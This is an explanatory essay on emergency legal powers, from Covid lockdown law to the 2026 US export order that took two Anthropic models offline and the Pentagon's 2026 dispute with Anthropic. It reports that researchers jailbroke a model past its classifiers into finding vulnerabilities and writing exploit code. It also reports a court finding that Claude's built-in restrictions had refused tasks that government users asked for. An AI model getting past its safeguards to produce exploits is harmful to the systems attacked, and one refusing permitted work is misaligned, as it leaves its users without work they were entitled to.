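The health secretary, Matt Hancock, used the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Parliament had amended it in 2008, after the outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS, to let ministers make regulations against the spread of infection. In urgent cases the regulations take effect at once and lapse after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, but long recesses do not count towards the 28 days. The House of Commons did not approve the first lockdown regulations until 4 May, more than five weeks after they took effect.

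The government could instead have used the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the country's main emergency law. It gives ministers even broader powers, including the power to amend acts of Parliament, but under tighter parliamentary control. Parliament can amend regulations made under the act, and they lapse within seven days unless both Houses approve them and expire after 30 days in any case.

Michael Gove, a senior minister, said that using the 2004 act would have invited a legal challenge, because the act was meant for a "bolt from the blue" and the government had seen the virus coming. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19* (2020) reports that every legal expert the committee asked about this argument rejected it. The act covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, and its explanatory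 notes mention epidemics. If Gove were right, ministers could hardly ever use the act, because someone has foreseen most disasters.

Ministers also said that there had been time to pass ordinary legislation. But the test in the act is whether existing laws are adequate, and the act does not mention laws that Parliament might still pass. The government left a lockdown power for England out of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed on 25 March, though it gave the Scottish and Northern Irish governments powers equivalent to those in the 1984 act.

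The best argument for the government's choice is that section 21(5) of the 2004 act makes emergency regulations a last resort. A minister may use them only if existing law might be too weak or too slow, or if checking whether it is adequate would risk serious delay. The 1984 act was available and quick. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) records that two former Supreme Court justices, Lady Hale and Lord Sumption, acknowledged this clause was a potential barrier, although both preferred the safeguards of the 2004 act.

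The clause also means that serious doubt about the 1984 act would have helped to justify using the 2004 act, so the government was unlikely to lack the power it needed under both. The choice between them mainly affected how closely Parliament could supervise the lockdown. The minister Penny Mordaunt came close to admitting this in an August 2020 letter. She defended the government's approach as giving "greater legal certainty", and counted early votes, amendments and regular renewal among the drawbacks of the 2004 act. The Commons committee called this troubling.

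### The challenge in Dolan

Simon Dolan, a businessman living in Monaco, challenged the regulations together with one of his employees and a school pupil. They were able to sue because an English court reviewing government action requires only a "sufficient interest" in the matter. Dolan's main argument was that the 1984 act lets magistrates restrict infected people or groups and that the minister's power was no wider, so the minister could not confine a whole population.

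England's Court of Appeal rejected this argument on 1 December 2020. In *R (Dolan and others) v SSHSC and another*, the judges wrote that the words granting the power "could not be broader". The act lists particular restrictions only as examples. Parliament had amended it to prepare for an epidemic, which a power limited to individuals could not have controlled. Dolan also relied on the principle that general or ambiguous words cannot override fundamental rights. The judges replied that these words were neither general nor ambiguous, since nobody doubted that a magistrate could restrict movement and the only question was whether a minister could do so for everyone. They thought that ministers could probably have used the 2004 act but did not have to.

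The act posed a difficulty for the government because it forbids ministers to use regulations to make people submit to isolation or quarantine. The judges took this as a sign that ministers could impose the other restrictions open to magistrates, such as limits on where a person goes. An instruction to stay at home, with exceptions for work, exercise and shopping, can reasonably count as such a limit. Oddly, England's stay-at-home order was lawful only if it was not a quarantine, although New Zealand's was lawful because it was one.

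The ruling came too late to affect the first lockdown, whose regulations the government had replaced in July. The judges still decided whether ministers had the power to make them, because ministers were making new regulations under the same section. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Yap and Jin's critical commentary, *R (Dolan) v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*. Dolan had challenged the regulations, not the announcement, so the case did not test the lockdown's legality in the three days before 26 March.

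Ministers left a longer gap that summer. On 30 July the health secretary said that people in parts of northern England were "banned" from meeting other households indoors from midnight, but the ban did not become law until 5 August.

### Why people complied, and whether a company would

New Zealanders mostly obeyed an instruction that had no legal force. The High Court thought they obeyed because they believed the law required it. The government's lawyers credited public spirit, an explanation that helped their case. There was little direct evidence for either explanation, and the judges inferred what people believed mainly from what officials had told the public. The judges also noted how many people had complained to the police about others breaking the rules, which suggests that the public thought the rules were legally binding. But people who are frightened of a virus have good reasons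 to stay at home whatever the law requires, and both motives probably played a part.

New Zealand's history suggests that people do not always comply in this way. During the 1925 polio epidemic, parents largely ignored the health department's directions to keep children away from crowds, and officials had to issue a binding proclamation. In 1947, with more public health messaging, most people complied voluntarily, although officials again closed the schools. In 2020 the cabinet expected to rely mainly on voluntary compliance but wanted regulators ready to use strong sanctions. Bloomfield testified that by early April people had grown anxious about whether others were following the rules, and he worried that this would weaken their commitment. An instruction without legal force may therefore lose its effect fairly quickly, even when most people support it.

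Organizations also complied with requests. England's schools stopped teaching most children on their premises in March 2020 because the government asked them to, and no legal order ever required it. The Court of Appeal therefore found no breach of the right to education. Many building sites closed even though official guidance allowed construction to continue. The Commons committee blamed confused messages and the closure of schools, since builders were not on the list of key workers whose children could still attend.

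These examples are only a rough guide to how a single well-advised AI company would respond if a government asked it to stop doing something. Schools depend on the state, and the builders faced the same danger as everyone else. Few households looked for the legal basis of the lockdowns, but a company would have its lawyers look for the legal basis of a request on the first day. It might also lose customers to competitors who carried on, whereas a lockdown applied to everybody. Even a willing company might ask for a binding order, because if stopping meant breaking contracts, an order would probably give it a better excuse than a request.

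Other pressures would push a company towards complying. Officials know whom they are dealing with, and they may buy from the company or regulate it, which would give them many ways to make trouble for it later. Its managers may also share the government's worry. But a lockdown can work even if some people disobey it, while a request to a single company whose product is the danger fails if that company refuses. Governments would also find it harder to get active help than a pause, since nearly everything people did without a legal duty in 2020 was staying away from places and from each other.

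A company's lawyers would also want to know whether the government could respond to a refusal with a lawful order. In both countries it could, and in New Zealand this required only a decision by Bloomfield. If no official had had that power, most citizens would probably not have noticed within nine days, but a company with good lawyers very likely would have.

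## The June 2026 export order that took two Anthropic models offline

One day in June 2026, senior officials telephoned Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, and asked it to withdraw its newest model. Anthropic did not agree. That evening the Commerce Department sent it a letter forbidding it to let foreigners use two of its models without a license. The letter relied on export-control law, which governs sending sensitive goods and know-how abroad. Within five hours Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. Officials withdrew the order 18 days later, before any judge had ruled on it.

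### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company let only a limited set of technology and security firms use it. The announcement led to talks with the White House about regulating such models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

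The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". By the same deadline, agencies had to design a voluntary framework that would let developers show the government such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

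This clause says only that section 3 creates no power to license AI models, though critics later quoted it as a promise that the government would not license them. Section 5 leaves intact whatever authority agencies already had, so a Commerce Department lawyer could reasonably conclude that the order did not stop the department from using its export powers. Still, an AI company reading the order in the first week of June would hardly have expected a compulsory shutdown the following week.

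### The release of Fable 5 and the jailbreak

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a few partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks. American and British officials had helped test these safeguards. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected.

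On Thursday 11 June Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to get around its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and provides it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

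The two sides give different accounts of the Friday. The government's version comes mostly from unnamed officials in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). By their account, the White House had the NSA look at Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urging him to take the model down and work with them on a fix. Amodei asked for more time and information but promised nothing, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Amodei had compared the dangers of Anthropic's technology to a nuclear bomb, so officials could not understand why he would leave a model with a known weakness online. One official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with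 us".

People close to Anthropic deny that anyone begged. They say the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a national security threat without describing it. Amodei assumed there had been a misunderstanding. He argued that the bypass was narrow and did not unlock the model's hacking abilities in general.

These accounts may be compatible. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have passed at 2:30, but Anthropic did not receive the letter until 5:21. So officials could have spent hours trying to persuade Amodei, as they say, while Anthropic experienced the whole afternoon as an ultimatum. Neither side disputes that officials wanted the model offline and that Amodei would not agree to it.

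### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The published evidence about the jailbreak favors Anthropic. The company reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published an analysis that contradicts it.

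Officials may have worried that if Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards with one trick, another might unlock the rest of Mythos's abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that Anthropic's defense assumes a control makes sense only if a model adds to what an adversary can already do. A government could instead restrict any model with a sensitive capability, because it cannot take back a capability that has spread. That policy would be defensible, but it would cover nearly every frontier model, and officials told Axios they had no plans to treat other models on the market as threats.

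They were also already worried about China. Some weeks before the jailbreak, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls over Mythos. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports the White House's claim that Anthropic had made the model available to a foreign organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the June order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations. Export law is better suited to concerns about foreign access than to the other concerns, but there is little public evidence that such access occurred.

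Some observers suspected that the order was motivated by a separate dispute, in which the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, denied any connection.

### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department used an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs an export license. These letters take effect immediately, without the public comment period a regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had used them fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular Chinese customers.

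Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the export order, a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before sending either model abroad or letting any foreign national use it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

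Anthropic said it was complying but disagreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night. It thought a narrow jailbreak didn't justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It said that no company could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Amodei had made the same argument in an essay that month, before the letter arrived.

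### Two grounds for one order

Lutnick cited two provisions. One was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

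Both provisions have problems. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick about them on 18 June in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They understood the 2018 act to require interagency consultation and public notice before the department could identify a technology as emerging, and they asked whether it had done both. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. He explained that is-informed letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that license applications do (S&P Global, 2026). That may be a good answer for a letter under the military-intelligence regulation, but it does not explain why the department could skip the steps in the statute on emerging technology.

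The military-intelligence regulation lets the Commerce Department act quickly, by private letter. But it concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's order applied to every foreigner, including Canadians and Japanese. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that foreign military intelligence services might well want a model with these hacking abilities, but finds no precedent for applying the regulation worldwide. Lutnick seems to have relied on the regulation to act quickly and on the statute to cover all foreigners, and a judge might have wanted a single provision that allowed him to do both.

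### Weights, outputs or access

Even if both grounds were sound, the department could require a license only for an export. Sending an item out of the country is an export. So is a "deemed export", in which an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, a company that showed controlled blueprints to an engineer from India in its Texas office would be treated as exporting technology to India.

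It is much less clear what is exported when a person in Toronto types a question into Fable 5 and gets an answer. It could be the model's weights, its outputs, or access to the model itself.

The weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers them the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the company's servers when people use the model over the internet, so controlling their export would not affect ordinary users. Inside the United States, such a control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and it might deny access to some of the researchers who could fix the problem. The Biden administration wrote a rule to control the export of weights, but Trump's Commerce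 Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

The models' answers are a more promising basis for applying the export rules to users. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer that taught someone to operate controlled hacking software might therefore count as technology, and the user would certainly have received it. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled items that the answers would help someone make or use. Dangerous answers would also justify a ban on all use only if the company's filters could not stop them, which the two sides disputed.

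The order restricted access to the models, but BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release of it. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code, so the Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to describe a chat with the model as a release.

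Commerce's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If enough answers amount to the technology, selling answers gives some of it away. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a version called object code that is nearly unreadable to people. A skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is good but not decisive, since the people who drafted that exclusion could not have had distillation in mind. Distillation also takes huge numbers of queries, so it would justify limits on suspicious bulk users much more easily than a ban on everyone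 without an American passport or green card.

Anthropic might also have argued that the law exempts software already in wide circulation, which the Harvard essay considers plausible. But that argument is hard to reconcile with the company's stronger one, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic has not put it into circulation.

### What a pending bill implies

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 act to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Crowell & Moring's *House passes Remote Access Security Act to limit adversaries' remote access* (2026) explains that BIS did not consider cloud computing services exports at the time. Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, the sponsors of a Senate version, had said in December that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access. The Senate had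 not passed the bill when Lutnick sent his letter in June.

If BIS already had this power, Congress would hardly need to grant it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators also pass laws to remove doubt. In the steel seizure case, Justice Black relied on a proposal that Congress had rejected, whereas Congress had rejected nothing here. Even so, government lawyers would have had to explain why 369 representatives voted to grant a power that BIS already had. The Senate version might not have helped them much anyway, because it covers only cloud infrastructure, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. It is aimed at people who rent advanced chips remotely and might not reach people who use a finished model.

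Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, wrote on 15 June that the government had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". The Harvard essay called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". They disagree less than these phrases suggest, because Rozenshtein also thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. He found the authority plausible mainly for weights and outputs. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and the letter's text weakened the argument about outputs, which was his main basis for applying the authority to ordinary users.

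Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the government's case that export law has always covered intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop a possible export first and settle the technical merits later. This is a good reason to act quickly, but it applies only if there was an export to stop. The order's legal basis was probably strong for the weights but weak for ordinary users, the people officials most wanted to cut off. A court might also have applied the major questions doctrine, since BIS was abandoning a long-held reading to claim control over who may use a whole type of product. But the order covered only two models from one company, and judges tend to defer to the executive on national security.

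The Treasury's sanctions power would not have been a safer choice. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the International Emergency Economic Powers Act bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The letter did not prohibit American citizens or permanent residents from using Fable 5. They lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users within a few hours.

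Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and used export controls to block the model for everybody. The evidence mostly supports this claim. Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before they mentioned foreigners in writing. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps for a few weeks. An American hacker would threaten those defenses as much as a foreign one. Officials wanted the power to halt an AI model, but no statute clearly gave it to them, so they used a rule about foreigners that would have the same effect. The legal theory was improvised, but the earlier threat over Mythos shows that they had thought of it before that afternoon.

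The same letter would have disrupted a company that checked its customers' identity documents much less, because the company could have kept serving Americans that evening. The letter would not have affected a model used only by American citizens and permanent residents, such as one a developer ran internally with only such staff, because no foreign person would receive anything. An export license requirement also does not stop a company from training a more powerful model. If the danger came from what a model did by itself rather than from who used it, excluding foreigners would barely reduce the danger. Developers now also have a reason to build nationality checks, which would make the next such order less effective at stopping all use of a model.

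The theory also caused problems abroad. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports a British member of Parliament's complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. French politicians said that a country that depends on others for its AI can lose access to it overnight. A power to suspend the model directly would have cut off the same users, but officials would not have had to write an order that targeted America's allies along with its adversaries.

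### The withdrawal and the lawsuit

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the controls on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

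Lutnick lifted the license requirement on conditions. Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) criticizes his letter for setting no criteria for reimposing it and offering no hearing or appeal.

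Anthropic also said it would give the government more early access to its models, assign staff to work with official testers, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of voluntary cooperation, and the company might have offered the rest anyway. But neither provision Lutnick had cited lets an official demand an AI company's staff or computers. Because the government had the power to halt, or at least a plausible claim to it, it gained some of what a power to direct would have given it.

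The only known legal challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order vacated. It argued that the order exceeded the powers granted by the 2018 act and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion had lost a product it was paying for, so it had a decent case that it had the right to sue, although the government could have replied that Anthropic had chosen to cut off its American users.

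No judge decided either question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the order comes from an interested party. Anthropic had the most obvious injury, but it negotiated instead of going to court. A company that needs an official's permission to reopen has a strong reason not to sue that official, especially if it expects to need his goodwill for its next product.

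### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial exemption, OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. The government had approved each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

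CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly two days later. A White House official disputed the source's account in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

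This was legally correct. The government needs no legal authority to make a request, and OpenAI was free to refuse. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen what happened to a competitor that refused. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that any developer tempted to skip the executive order's process now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. The program is voluntary, but the choice Kessler described is not entirely free. OpenAI may still have shared the government's concerns, or simply judged that good relations were worth a 13-day delay.

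### The unpublished framework and the charge of licensing

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Some details came out after technology companies met officials at the White House on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would exempt cheaper, openly available models. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) observed that big companies had read the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out.

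The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime that Congress never authorized. The think tank opposes Trump on most issues, but people with other politics have said much the same. Its evidence is fairly good. A licensing system needs somebody who approves releases, a standard for approval, and a penalty for releasing without approval. The Anthropic order supplied a penalty, and OpenAI waited for something that at least resembled approval. One official told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. The missing part is the standard, which the public cannot see.

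The charge is overstated if it means every developer must now obtain permission. Officials said they did not regard less capable models as threats, and a scheme without legal force still depends on companies' cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that dangerous models could instead escape review if major developers declined to take part or the criteria were too narrow. A secret voluntary scheme backed by an uncertain threat can put too much pressure on a company that fears the government and too little on one willing to go to court.

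The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic, Rozenshtein and the think tank disagree about how badly the government behaved, but they agree that the main remedy is a statute.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic things that outsiders did not know, such as which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The legal position was no clearer. Lutnick's letter of 30 June left Commerce free to reimpose the license requirement on Anthropic, and no court had decided whether using an AI model over the internet is an export.

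## The Pentagon's attempt to direct an AI company in February 2026

Four months before officials used the June export order to take two Anthropic models offline, the Defense Department wanted the company to keep supplying Claude to the military but drop two limits on how the military could use it. Forcing a supplier to do that requires a direction power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the one in the Defense Production Act, but when Anthropic refused, he barred the company from military work instead. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether he acted lawfully.

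### Two limits in a contract

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong, based on facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

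In the fall of 2025, officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording into every AI contract.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law was not enough. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

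Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits on these uses would have constrained the military little, and the quarrel was mainly about who decides. Hegseth held that no vendor should have a veto over the armed forces. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave a more practical reason, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an operation. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors.

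### The ultimatum and the orders of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

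Amodei publicly refused on Thursday. On Friday at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have covered a defense contractor's purely civilian work.

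Neither man mentioned the Defense Production Act. But Hegseth declared that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened the company with the "Full Power of the Presidency" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. These statements come close to directing a company without citing any law. Nobody tested them, because Amodei had already offered to help with a handover.

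The two threats are hard to reconcile. An order under the act would have treated Claude as essential to national defense, while the designation treated it as a danger. Officials could perhaps reply that a military can need a product and still distrust the company that makes it. That worry is coherent, but it is a reason to replace the supplier gradually and does not explain a ban on contractors' civilian dealings with the company.

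### The designation in the courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes. A 2010 law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a risky supplier from sensitive national security systems. A 2018 law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, gives agencies a similar power. Anthropic had to sue twice because a company challenges the use of the first law in an ordinary federal court but can challenge the use of the second only in the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington.

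Lin blocked the designation under the 2010 law in March and ruled against the government on almost every claim on 27 August. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise subvert" a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them, and had given it no chance to respond first.

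The dates in the record damaged the government's case. Its entire justification was in a four-page memorandum by Michael dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael e-mailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Michael had also warned in the memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government's lawyers then argued that the real danger was that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future update.

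Lin's ruling on the contractor ban is the clearest finding that officials lacked legal authority. The 2010 law lets the secretary keep a supplier out of certain systems, but it does not let him forbid defense contractors to deal with that supplier elsewhere. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that the president lacked the power to tell agencies to stop using its products, but she blocked agencies from carrying out his order because it was retaliation. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

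The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's policies, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over its lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). This is the Pentagon's best argument, and it would justify ending the contract, which Lin allowed.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case proceeded, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in an active military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design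 Claude to refuse national security tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on regulating AI.

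Differences in the two laws' wording explain part of the disagreement. The 2010 law refers to an "adversary" who might "otherwise subvert" a system, while the 2018 law covers any person who might "otherwise manipulate" one. The majority read "manipulate" as to arrange or control skillfully, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant hostile actors who use deception, and warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable.

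Henderson's argument is stronger. The list also includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and courts usually read a catch-all in light of the words before it, as the Supreme Court did with the CDC's list of fumigation and pest control. Software companies routinely enforce license terms, and nobody would ordinarily call that sabotage. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism, though CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. The majority's ruling is still easier to defend than the government's case in California, because the ruling concerned only the department's own supply chain, where courts rarely second-guess a defense secretary.

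On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, despite Lin's ruling on the other statute.

### Three demands under the Defense Production Act

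Hegseth never said exactly what he would have ordered Anthropic to do under the Defense Production Act. The act contains several powers that differ greatly in strength:

- Title I lets the president require a company to fill a defense order before its other orders. It also lets him require a capable company to accept such an order in the first place.
- Title I also lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defense.
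- Title III lets him encourage production with loans, purchases and subsidies.
- Title VII lets the government collect information from companies.

The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein (2026) analyzed the threat under this text in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. He concluded that whether the law supports the threat depends on what the government demands. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but in February he conceded a good deal to the government.

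Suppose first that the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude ahead of other customers. It could almost certainly get it. Agencies routinely use the priority power, including for software, and the law on it is settled. In an emergency, the government could use it to be served first if there wasn't enough computing power to run a model for every customer. But Anthropic was already willing to sell, so this power would not have helped Hegseth.

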